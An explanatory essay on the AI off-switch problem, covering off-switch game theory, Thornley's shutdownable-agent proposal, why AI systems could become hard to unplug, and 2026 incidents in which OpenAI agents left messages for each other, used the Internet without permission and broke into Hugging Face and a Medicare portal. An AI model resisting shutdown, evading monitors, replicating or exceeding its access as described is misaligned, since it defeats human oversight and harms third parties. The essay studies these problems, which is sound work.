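| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring to a perfect human | Deferring pays if the human's error rate is below |
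|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is certain its action is worth +10 expects only 10 × (1 − *e*) from deferring, so it loses by deferring to anyone who ever errs. In the top row, a robot that doesn't trust the human switches itself off, which is safe, but in the other rows it goes ahead without asking.

People would sometimes want a machine not to accept being switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and say it would be irresponsible to give the toddler a big red off switch. The car's task is clear, and the toddler is a poor judge of whether the car is doing it. However, a superintelligent machine might see the same gap in judgement between itself and any adult.

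For a robot whose beliefs about *u* follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², they put this trade-off in a formula. The advantage of deferring over the best alternative is

Δ = *σ*² E[*π*′] − |*μ*| Pr(*C*).

Here *π*′ measures how strongly the human's decision responds to the true value of the action, and Pr(*C*) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot therefore does better by deferring when it is very uncertain and the human's decisions closely follow the action's true value. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

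Designers have to limit the robot's uncertainty, even though the formula might suggest maximizing it, because a robot with no idea what people want is useless. In the simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Making it more uncertain than that reduced its value more when it had more actions to choose from. A company that wanted the best performance would therefore have a reason to leave out some of the uncertainty that keeps the robot from disabling its off switch.

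The basic game also assumes that the human knows at least as much as the robot about whether the action is good. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption. If each side has information that the other lacks, a robot helping a perfectly rational human may sometimes do best to avoid shutdown, and giving either side more information can make the robot defer less as well as more. For example, a person might reason sensibly but press the switch because a harmless process looks alarming, which the robot would see as a mistake.

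### A machine that no longer needs to ask

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged another limitation, which is that the robot in their game can learn about *u* only from the human's decision. They wrote that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself.

This could happen with the same numbers. Suppose the robot with 60% confidence can block the switch, give up 1 point to study people, and so learn *u* exactly. It then expects 6 − 1 = 5 points, while deferring straight away yields an expected 6 − 14*e*. Blocking the switch is better if the human errs more than one time in 14, or about 7% of the time.

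A machine that has learned everything it can about what people want has no further reason to defer to them. Yudkowsky and others at MIRI call this the problem of fully updated deference. If the machine can foresee reaching that point, it has a reason to avoid shutdown now. This does little harm if the machine has learned what people want, but it may have learned something else, and then people would no longer have any way to correct it.

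The Astral Codex Ten essay *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the problem with an absurd example. A machine thinks that people want the universe filled with blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples, and considers each equally likely. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer reaches for the off switch. The machine now knows that blue paperclips were wrong. Accepting shutdown may be better than acting on its next guess, because people will go on to pursue whatever they really want. But it can do better still by refusing to shut down, finding out that people's favourite colour is red, and filling the universe with red paperclips.

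The essay also includes an exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky. Russell answered that a machine could become certain of such a bad objective only if its designers had given every other possibility, including the truth, a probability of zero. A machine with broader starting beliefs would remain uncertain, act cautiously and ask permission. He also argued that "keep observing" is an action that the machine should propose and let people veto, unless observing is sure to be harmless, because the machine might be blocking train tracks while it observes. And if the machine were slightly wrong about what people want, so that they got 99.9% of what they could have had, they would probably still be far better off than by their own efforts.

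Yudkowsky replied that a machine stops asking when it no longer expects useful new evidence, which can happen well before it is certain. He thought any rule people know how to write for learning human wishes would have settled on something disastrous by then. He accepted that a machine with a perfect rule would do what people want, but said it still wouldn't let them switch it off or correct a mistake in the rule.

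According to the essay, the two men disagreed mainly about whether a machine could form a wrong picture of human wishes that nobody could correct. Russell was right if it couldn't, and Yudkowsky was right if it could. Russell's point about proposing to keep observing is good as long as people rarely make mistakes, but the table above shows how little error a confident robot will tolerate. Uncertainty is therefore most useful early, while the machine still has a lot to learn. Later, safety depends on whether it learned the right thing, which is the alignment problem again.

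Russell's design also faces a practical difficulty, because it assumes that engineers can write the uncertainty into the machine. The essay argues that nobody knows how to train a system to reason this way. Russell answered that this applies only to AI based on deep learning, and that future systems may combine deep learning with parts that engineers can program directly.

### Thornley's theorems

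The philosopher Elliott Thornley has looked for a design that doesn't require the machine to learn what people want. He first examined how general the difficulty is. Soares and colleagues had considered only machines that maximise a utility function, and *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems about a wider class. A machine in this class can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Under fairly modest conditions, such as consistent preferences and the ability to think one step ahead, a machine that prefers to stay on will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers to be off will try to cause one.

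So a safe machine should have no preference about whether it is switched off, but Thornley showed that this is hard to combine with being useful. Take a machine that can discover between 0 and 5 facts in either a short life or a long one. To be useful, it has to prefer more facts to fewer. If it has no preference between a short life with 5 facts and a long life with 3, it must prefer a long life with 4 facts to that same short life, because it prefers 4 facts to 3. For each short life, there can therefore be at most one long life where the machine has no preference between the two. This means it can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 possible pairs of a short and a long life, and in the other 30 it has a reason to interfere with the button.

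A useful machine will sometimes accept a worse result now for a better one later. In the remaining theorem, Thornley proved that such a machine will in some cases also accept a worse result now to control what happens to the button later. The more patient the machine is, the more it will sacrifice for that control. This weakens the hope that machines will leave the button alone because interfering takes time and effort.

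Thornley uses the theorems as a guide, because a machine that accepts shutdown must violate at least one of their conditions. He proposes violating completeness. If a machine with complete preferences has no preference between two options, it values them equally, so any small improvement to one makes the machine prefer it. People's preferences do not always work this way. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, gives the example of someone who has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but who prefers mint with chips to plain mint.

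Thornley suggests training machines to have "preferences only between same-length trajectories" (POST), where a trajectory is a possible life of the machine. Such a machine prefers a short life with 5 facts to a short life with 4, but it has no preference between a short life and a long one, however many facts each contains. He defines a lack of preference by behaviour, so if the machine had to choose directly between a short life and a long one, it would choose at random.

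A machine that chose at random whether to obey its off switch would be useless. Thornley responds that a competent machine never faces a choice between a certain early shutdown and a certain late one, because every option carries some chance of each. He argues that a POST machine will not give up anything to change those chances.

His example is a machine that has gone wrong and whose only goal is paperclips. People want to shut it down. If it resists, it loses one paperclip, but its chance of a late shutdown rises from 10% to 90%.

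| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips if shutdown comes early | 1 (90% chance) | 0 (10% chance) |
| Paperclips if shutdown comes late | 3 (10% chance) | 2 (90% chance) |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser resists shutdown because its expected output is 1.8 paperclips if it resists and only 1.2 if it allows shutdown. Thornley's machine compares the options separately for early and late shutdown. Allowing shutdown yields more paperclips in both cases, 1 rather than 0 if it comes early and 3 rather than 2 if it comes late. The machine therefore allows shutdown, even though its only goal is to make paperclips. The proposal's main attraction is that the off switch would still work when alignment had failed.

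This way of reasoning would often be foolish in a person. Thornley borrows the case of a shady character who offers to protect your parked car for $10. Whether you come back to an intact windscreen or a smashed one, you will wish you had kept the money. Yet you should pay, because paying makes a smashed windscreen much less likely. The argument for refusing fails because you prefer an intact windscreen to a smashed one, whereas the POST machine has no preference between a long life and a short one.

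### What the proposal costs

Thornley's proof covers only cases in which resisting uses some of the machine's resources, such as time or computing power. Resistance that uses none is probably rare, but a superintelligent machine might find ways to resist that use very little.

A machine that is indifferent to how long it runs will not go to any trouble to avoid shutdown or to make shutdown easier, so it would make no effort to repair a broken off switch. Thornley accepts that his aim is narrower than corrigibility, which includes such repairs. Developers would also have to make sure that an accident did not count as a shutdown, or the machine would make no effort to avoid accidents. Thorstad objects more broadly that technical fixes of this kind carry a high "safety tax", meaning that they make a machine less useful.

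Thornley chose this condition partly because it seemed easy to train. Engineers can put a machine through the same task many times and give it less reward each time it chooses a lifespan it has chosen before. If it can't remember its earlier choices, it can avoid repeating itself only by choosing at random. Thornley and colleagues reported in 2025 that the method worked well on some simple learning agents. In *Towards shutdownable agents* (2026), Cullen, Garland and colleagues studied whether the habit of choosing at random generalises in language models. This matters because the proposal is meant for machines that will face choices in the wider world that did not come up in training.

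Other researchers have returned to the aims of 2015. Nayebi (2026) restates the five properties and argues that corrigibility is a more "universally neutral" target than all human values, since people who disagree about values may still agree that they should be able to correct a machine. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines ideas from Russell and Thornley. It treats shutdown as a game in which the machine serves human preferences that it doesn't fully know, and argues that those preferences must also be incomplete. Non-Archimedean utilities are scores in which no amount of one thing can make up for the loss of another. Such scores would avoid the weakness of an ordinary penalty, which a valuable enough task can outweigh.

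Tests are also expanding beyond the single mathematics task used by Schlatter and colleagues. *ShutdownMod* (October 2026) presents a way to turn any record of an AI agent's work into a shutdown test. Researchers could use it to check whether a model that accepts shutdown during a mathematics exercise also accepts it halfway through a long job for a customer.

### Does a machine have to be either unstoppable or easy to stop?

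Some critics think all this work is pointless. They argue that if a superintelligence can do practically anything, no utility function will constrain it, however clever, and if it can't, people can just use an ordinary off switch.

These designs are meant to determine what the machine tries to do, whereas the first half of this dilemma treats a utility function as a restraint that a strong enough machine could break. Thornley's paperclip machine might be able to defeat every guard in the building, but it would still allow shutdown because it prefers that to resisting. Greater ability would make it better at acting on its preferences and would give it no new reason to change them. An omnipotent machine with the wrong preferences would be unstoppable, which is a reason to work on the preferences before anybody builds one.

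The second half leaves out everything between a pocket calculator and a god. Humans are in that range, and they can be stopped, but not always by pressing a button, because they can hide, lie, run away or find allies. A machine with roughly human abilities and an Internet connection could do some of the same things while being nowhere near omnipotent.

The critics are right that weaker machines usually do have a switch that works. This gives researchers time to train the machines, test them and correct their mistakes, although the treacherous turn limits how much such tests can show. The critics are also right that engineers understand little of what they build. Engineers can write an equation for exactly what a machine should prefer, but training may produce slightly different preferences. Soares and colleagues wanted a machine that would help its makers find and fix such errors, and Thornley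 chose a condition simple enough that training might get it right.

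## Could people reach the switch in time, and would they use it?

The non-interference condition could hold because a design like Thornley's works or because the machine is too weak to resist shutdown. Even then, and even with a working switch, people would need access to the switch, and would have to detect the problem and decide to shut the machine down.

There are good reasons to think people could manage all three. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall that a local cut-off is "probably technically trivial", because "you literally unplug a cable". If a company controls the servers, cutting their power or network connection may be enough. Vermeer believed local measures could have dealt with the incidents seen so far. He takes the danger of rogue AI seriously enough to have studied how a government might fight one.

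In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that people lose control only if capable AI systems also gain power. They expect AI to keep getting more capable, but they would rather keep power from such systems, whereas people who worry about superintelligence tend to assume the systems will gain power and so try to give them good aims.

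They think discussions of control dwell too much on two extremes: leaving safety decisions to the AI, and having a person approve everything it does. In the second case, the person soon starts approving actions without checking them, or a less careful competitor drops the check and wins. Engineering and computer security offer many ordinary methods between these extremes. Monitoring alerts a person when a system departs from its expected behaviour. A circuit breaker automatically stops the system when it crosses a set limit. Under the rule of "least privilege", a program gets only the access its task requires. Designers can also make a system's actions reversible.

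These methods help satisfy *d* + *c* + *s* < *T*, the condition that people notice, decide and cut the power before the damage becomes irreversible. Monitoring shortens *d*, a circuit breaker reduces *c* to almost nothing, and reversible actions lengthen *T*. This makes the plan a good deal better than a quick switch alone.

The plan depends on Narayanan and Kapoor's explicit assumption that AI will not be meaningfully more capable than people assisted by AI. They predicted, for example, that AI would not clearly beat trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

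The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects this assumption. It predicts that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years and become capable enough to make such limits irrelevant. If that is right, Narayanan and Kapoor's safeguards would still be useful for the systems that companies sell today, but people could not rely on them against a superintelligence.

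### The Internet, the chimpanzees and the Neanderthals

In his 2015 talk, Bostrom responded to "we'd just shut it off" by asking where the off switch to the Internet was, and why the chimpanzees or the Neanderthals hadn't flicked the off switch to humanity, since "they certainly had reasons" (Amara). He pointed out that people do have an off switch, and mimed choking. He answered that a human being is "an intelligent adversary" who can foresee threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligence would be much better at this.

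The Internet is hard to switch off because too much depends on it and nobody owns it. The first reason applies quite well to AI, but the second mostly doesn't, because a company that sells access to its own AI model knows which data centres run it and can stop them, though this would cost it money. The comparison would become accurate if copies of a model spread to computers that nobody could list. The physicist Aguirre, in *Couldn’t we just turn AGI off*, makes the more careful claim that people may "someday" find AI systems as hard to turn off as social media or the Internet.

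The comparison with chimpanzees leaves out people's main advantage, which is that they build AI systems, supply their electricity and decide whether to start them. Chimpanzees never had that kind of control over humans. A closer comparison would be a troop of chimpanzees raising the first human in a cage. The chimpanzees would start in a strong position, but keeping it would depend on whether they saw a reason to act while the human was still small.

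Neanderthals had no such advantage either. Modern humans replaced them over thousands of years, for reasons that researchers still dispute, and a Neanderthal probably never had clear grounds to act against humanity as a whole. If AI systems gain influence gradually, people with a switch in front of them may likewise never have a clear reason to use it. Bostrom used the Neanderthals to illustrate a clever adversary, but they may better illustrate a failure to detect the danger in time.

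### What makes a system hard to unplug

Officials at the British Foreign Office once asked a visiting AI researcher whether people could just unplug an AI that became too dangerous. The researcher later wrote an answer that lists six properties and deliberately focuses mainly on the mechanics of unplugging rather than the machine's motives. The table matches each property to the condition it mainly threatens.

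| Property | Why it makes unplugging harder | Condition it threatens |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The system gains power faster than people can react | Detection |
| Concealment | People do not notice its power, or do not see that its effects are harmful | Detection |
| Redundancy | The system keeps running when one part fails | Access |
| Replication | Copies or growth put it in more places | Access |
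| Dependence | Switching it off would damage things people value | Decision |
| Defence | It can use weapons, hacking, propaganda or legal protection | Non-interference |

Several of these properties can arise without the machine planning them. Software engineers treat a single point of failure as a serious fault, so they design services to keep running even if somebody unplugs a power supply. This serves their customers, but it also removes the single plug that the unplug retort relies on. The researcher expected dependence to cause trouble first, and thought emotional attachment might matter as much as money. People who regard an AI system as a friend may object to turning it off.

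The list shows how unplugging could fail but not how likely that is. Some of the properties also work against each other. For example, a system that copies itself quickly is easier to notice. Most of these properties also come in degrees. A bank's fraud-detection program is redundant and useful, but the bank could still turn it off over a weekend.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist and longtime AI safety researcher, answers the unplug retort by pointing to redundancy and replication. In an interview quoted in shanzson's *Top 10 Most compelling arguments against Superintelligent AI*, he calls the retort silly and asks whether you can turn off a computer virus. He then says of the digital currency, "Turn off Bitcoin network. Go ahead, I'll wait". He argues that both are distributed systems, and that a superintelligence would also be smarter than the people trying to stop it.

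A virus is a small program that can run unnoticed on almost any computer, whereas a leading AI model is a very large file that needs expensive chips. The model therefore has far fewer places to hide, and whoever pays for the chips has a reason to ask what they are doing. This difference may shrink, because running a model takes much less computing power than training it, as Colgan and colleagues noted. Companies also routinely remove viruses from their own computers. The viruses that survive on neglected machines do limited harm, but a surviving copy of a superintelligence might do a great deal.

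Bitcoin keeps running because thousands of people choose to run its software, and many of them earn money from it. Most people with a rogue AI on their computer would want to remove the AI. shanzson suggests that an AI agent could get round this by holding digital currency and renting computing power. The comparison with Bitcoin therefore works better for an AI that can pay its hosts than for one that has to steal from them. A commenter on the post accepts that people could probably still shut down a centralised system, and adds that they might spot a copy being made by watching for sudden transfers as large as a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

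### What it would take to switch off an AI worldwide

Vermeer was confident about unplugging a system in one place, but he told Hall that doing so on a global scale would be "an almost impossible thing to do". He had examined the question in detail for RAND in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025). His scenario was an AI that has spread around the world, can survive without human maintenance and poses an imminent threat of catastrophe. He considered three ways the United States might respond alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect.

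The most drastic option is to explode nuclear warheads high above the ground. Each explosion sends out an electromagnetic pulse that creates high voltages in wires and can destroy electronics. At the peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, a wire one centimetre long picks up 500 volts, enough to ruin small components. But a windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse tenfold, which would leave 50 volts in the same wire. Vermeer thinks large data centres may be especially well shielded. Nobody can know how much damage the pulse would do without setting one off.

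The electromagnetic pulse from a single nuclear explosion covers only about 100,000 square kilometres at more than three-quarters of its peak strength. Covering the mainland United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and a tenth of the world's land about 150. The pulses would also wreck power grids and communications that people would need to fight back. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of an attack and respond with their own weapons. Vermeer concluded that using the pulses may not be a viable option.

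His second option, shutting down the Internet, amounts to a literal answer to Bostrom's question about the off switch. There are three places where a government might look for one:

- **Routing.** The networks that make up the Internet tell one another which addresses they can reach. If the largest backbone companies all withdrew this information at once, most of the Internet would become unreachable. The US government would need control of nearly all these companies at the same time, and most of them are probably based abroad.
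- **Names.** The domain name system translates the name of a website into a numerical address. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of this system, and nine of the twelve are American, so Vermeer thinks this might be easier. But many other computers keep copies of the information, so most lookups would probably keep working for about a day. A capable AI could also use the numerical addresses directly.
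- **Cables and buildings.** There are more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Satellites and private links would keep the rest going.

The Internet has several partial off switches, controlled by different people, and none of them would reliably stop a clever AI. Using them would also disrupt banking, traffic control, public safety and much else. Even a complete shutdown would only stop the AI from spreading and coordinating its copies. People would still have to find and remove every copy, and organise this without the Internet.

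The third option is to send other AI systems after the rogue one. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto the same computers and use up the computing power, while "hunter/killer" AI would find and delete the rogue AI's copies. The hunters could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to rely on whatever computing power it could steal. But a hunter might itself escape control if people gave it enough freedom to win, and might lose if they restrained it tightly. Vermeer thinks AI tools are somewhat more likely to work than the other options, though they are highly speculative. LeCun was much more confident in 2019, when he said that a specialised defender would win every time.

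Vermeer concluded that existing tools probably would not work against an AI that had already spread worldwide, that governments should make plans with partners before a crisis, and that preventing one matters most. His study, which he calls preliminary, left out local measures such as cutting the power to data centres, so it doesn't show that those would fail. He suggests that cutting the power would probably be better than a nuclear pulse where people know which data centres to target. The unplug retort is strongest if people act while the system is still in buildings they know about, so much depends on how soon they notice that something is wrong.

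### How long OpenAI took to notice in 2026

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a useful test because the AI agents ran on OpenAI's own systems and the company could stop them. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The June alert comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which reports on the company's technical account.

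| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using the Internet without permission and leaving messages for one another |
| 27 June | A security tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity |
| 5–8 July | After a system failure, OpenAI's security team repairs the affected system, and agents get back onto the Internet on the last day |
| 10–13 July | Agents obtain access to Hugging Face and break into its systems |
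| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and to start stopping the test runs |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in, tells Hugging Face and makes its role public |

OpenAI could reach the switch and began stopping the runs on the day of the alert, but the alert came nine days after the agents first gained access to Hugging Face. Sources told Bloomberg that the attack itself took hours, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). In the inequality, *s* was short, but *d* alone was far longer than *T*. This was the problem Wiener had warned about in 1960, that people might not know when to turn a machine off until it was too late.

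Accounts of the dates differ. IANS Research's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Breach Exposes a Blind Spot in Agent Monitoring* (2026) cites Reuters' sources, who said OpenAI worked out on 16 July, after Hugging Face's announcement, that its agent was responsible. If so, OpenAI took three days to begin stopping the runs, and some of the delay came from deciding what to do. In both accounts, Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did.

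Hugging Face had contained the intrusion by then, but it had no way to switch off the agents. People who say "just unplug it" usually imagine one person who sees the danger and reaches for the plug. If the victim detects the danger but another company controls the switch, the time they take to find and tell each other adds to the time needed for a shutdown.

People inside OpenAI had likewise seen part of the problem in late May, but the leaders who handled the system failure on 5 July did not know about the agents' message board or understand what it meant. They treated the incident as an ordinary security fault, repaired it and resumed the tests. The detection condition is therefore met only if the information reaches someone who understands it and has the authority to stop the system.

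OpenAI says that its newer monitoring system, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would probably have been enough time to stop the runs before the break-in. Under a new rule, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

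This supports the retort, because the failure had a fairly simple cause. OpenAI had monitors of this kind but did not run them on these tests. But the claim is about a past incident, and OpenAI used what it learned from reviewing that incident to make a monitor better at recognising the behaviour involved. If the newer system had the same help, its success on this case is weaker evidence of how it would do on an unfamiliar one.

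Results from Anthropic suggest how large the gap may be. Scribner reports that the company tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each ten times. The monitoring reliably caught only eight. Twenty escaped detection in all ten runs, so checking repeatedly may not help. Anthropic's researchers designed these attacks specially, so the figures don't show how often monitors miss everyday misbehaviour.

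The delay was longer in Australia. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached public and non-public files. OpenAI discovered the breach only in mid-August, when the Hugging Face incident led it to review earlier activity. It emailed the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) gives these dates, drawing on press reports and OpenAI's statement.

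The message went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. They read it on 11 September, told the national cyber agency on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays in Canberra too. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026).

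Detection took about two of the nearly three months, and most of the rest passed because OpenAI decided to finish investigating before it told anyone. No off switch could have helped in August, because the agent had got into the portal two months earlier. If OpenAI had not gone back through its records after the Hugging Face incident, it might have taken longer to find the breach. Neither case involved a machine biding its time, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. The agents at OpenAI left messages for one another and caused a system failure, yet people missed what was going on.

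### Who would decide to use the switch?

Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, told Hall that people would have to decide when to use a kill switch, possibly before they had all the information. Vermeer added that even where a kill switch is trivial to build, "the incentives are just not aligned" to use it, because shutting down a system is expensive and helps competitors.

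Suppose a shutdown costs a company $10 million, and the system, if dangerous, will do $1 billion of damage. If the company would have to pay for all the damage, it should shut the system down whenever the chance of danger is above 1%. If it would have to pay for only a tenth, it saves money by waiting until the chance is above 10%. Dependence on the system also raises the threshold. If hospitals and banks rely on it and a shutdown costs $100 million in all, even an official who cares equally about everybody's losses would wait until the chance reached 10%. Early warnings are usually uncertain, so a higher threshold means a later decision.

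*Can we just pull the plug?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that it is already hard to get companies "to turn off their revenue streams". It says that when companies saw models planning to steal their own weights, they found reasons to dismiss each case, such as that the model was too incompetent to succeed or that the test was artificial. Each reason could be correct, but they would all sound just as plausible before a serious escape, so a company that always accepts them will never act on a warning.

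OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident counts against the claim that companies never stop. It quarantined the model mainly responsible, paused a type of training on its latest models and, in late August, was still holding back its largest planned run of that type. It described the cost and delay as significant. But the model was a research system with no customers, and OpenAI said the incident did not affect its products. The company has shown that it will interrupt research after a public break-in. It is less clear whether it would withdraw a popular product because of an ambiguous warning.

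Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to help, because "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense". Their best example is self-driving cars, where Waymo has been cautious and successful while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. They admit that social media went differently, partly because people can rarely trace a particular harm to one company's product. The 2026 incidents were similarly hard to trace. Hugging Face could see that an AI agent had attacked it, but OpenAI established whose agent it was. The Australian government did not know about its breach until OpenAI told it. Customers and regulators can't punish a company for harm they don't know it caused, which is one reason for the laws some politicians have proposed.

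A government might make the decision instead. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which participants played the most senior members of the US National Security Council during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They had to work out what the attack meant for national security, discuss what to do and recommend a response. The time this takes is part of *c*, the time people need to decide, and the agents would continue their attack during it.

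Companies and governments may also lack authority over the system that needs to be switched off. *Bostrom should modify his standard reply*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, argues that Bostrom's talk missed the possibility that terrorists could release an AI on purpose, even if careful developers could contain their own perfectly. Another reader replied that this is an additional reason to worry and doesn't make Bostrom's original concern less important, which seems right. A switch protects people only if the system's owners are willing to use it or a government can find and compel them.

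Deciding in advance can remove some of the delay. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that companies without the right policies "have no prayer in a kill switch system". OpenAI's 30-minute rule is one such policy. It makes a pause the default, so staff need a reason to let the agents continue. The rule is easiest to follow when a pause disrupts little, as in a research test. For a service that hospitals use, a half-hour interruption could do harm, and a few false alarms might lead managers to weaken the rule.

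OpenAI eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems, which would take people out of the decision. An automatic system could act in seconds, but it would still have to detect the danger.

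## What would a legally required AI kill switch have to do?

In the summer of 2026, some of the people most worried about AI began asking governments to require an off switch, which people had for decades offered as a reason not to worry. US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, days after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

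*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), an announcement from Congressman Ted Lieu's office, includes statements from the bill's supporters. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence, called the bill a great step in the right direction and added that the risk of human extinction needs more work. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI pointed out that no law guarantees that the biggest developers "can actually shut a system down". People who offer the unplug retort assume that a working switch exists, but the bill's supporters think it may not exist unless somebody makes companies build it. Their position is close to what Davis proposed to engineers in 2015.

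### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to a company that runs an AI system, offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The computing power used to develop the system must be worth more than $100 million at current cloud prices. Systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The Act would therefore not cover a company that had trained a superintelligence in secret and sold nothing. Computing also gets cheaper, so a system developed with $150 million of computing could later fall below the threshold without becoming any safer. The Department of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions every year, which could fix both problems.

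Lieu's office describes the main duty as keeping the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down a system. The text specifically requires a company to be able to stop inference (running a trained model to produce answers), end all users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. It lists throttling (slowing the system or rationing its use) only among the milder measures that the department must consider requiring. These also include disabling a single capability and moving customers to a backup or an earlier version.

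The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their agreement. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, though the order would stay in force meanwhile. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. It would have to preserve the model's weights, so investigators could study the system, but somebody could also steal or restart it.

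| Provision | Condition it mainly serves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Companies must be able to stop a system and cut off its users | Access | Copies on other people's computers |
| Companies must report an incident within 15 days of learning of it | Detection | Incidents that nobody notices |
| The Secretary can order a shutdown after an incident | Decision | Dangers that have not yet led to an incident |
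| Fines reach $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an order | Decision | Companies that earn more by carrying on |
| A system's sabotage of a shutdown counts as an incident | Non-interference | Sabotage that succeeds |

The larger fine comes to $7.3 billion over a year. That would ruin a company near the $500 million threshold, but one of the biggest developers might earn more than that from the system it was refusing to stop. The government could also take such a company to court.

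The reporting rule would have made only a modest difference in Australia. A 15-day limit might have shortened the 84-day gap between the Medicare breach and OpenAI's email by about 11 days, and the report would have gone to Washington, not Canberra.

The Act does least for non-interference, because penalties on a company cannot deter a machine. The news site Semafor objected that clever models can resist a shutdown by copying themselves, hiding their motives or disabling the switch, and that researchers have caught models trying all three. Under the Act, hiding a capability or an action from a monitor is an incident even if nobody gets hurt, so the government could step in early if somebody caught the machine doing it. The Act doesn't require a drill to show that the switch works against a system that resists, and the department would verify a shutdown only after ordering one.

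### Would it have covered the incidents that inspired it?

Lieu's office says the bill addresses two events from 2026, the Hugging Face break-in and a June government order that made Anthropic withdraw two models. The emergency power probably would not have applied to either.

A "covered incident" has to happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability, so OpenAI could have argued that the exception applied. The government could have replied that the Act defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. The bill may fit the incident poorly because it was drafted before the attack was public. The copy on Lieu's website has a drafting stamp of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in. In any case, Hugging Face had contained the attack by the time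 OpenAI noticed it, so a shutdown order would have come too late.

In June, the government feared that people could bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's models and use them for hacking. A model that helps a hacker is following a user's instructions, which is not obviously a loss of control. Misuse would clearly qualify only if the model did something its developer or operator did not intend, and this had killed at least ten people or done $100 million of damage. The government could have asked Anthropic to suspend suspicious accounts, but it would probably have needed another law to withdraw the models before any harm occurred.

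The House bill had not left committee by 15 September, according to Hall. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that Kennedy, a Republican, was then about to introduce his own bill to require developers to build in a shutdown mechanism. Senators in both parties expected no AI bill to advance. The House bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

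### Earlier laws and Clark's suggestion

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown". This meant stopping a model's training as well as its use, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act does not mention training. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security because smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

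SB 1047 would have had the developer operate the kill switch, and the state would have had to go to court to force its use. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful AI Models?* nevertheless calls the bill the most direct attempt to legislate a kill switch that governments could use. The shutdown requirement covered only copies that the developer controlled, which made it possible to obey but left out the copies that would be hardest to stop.

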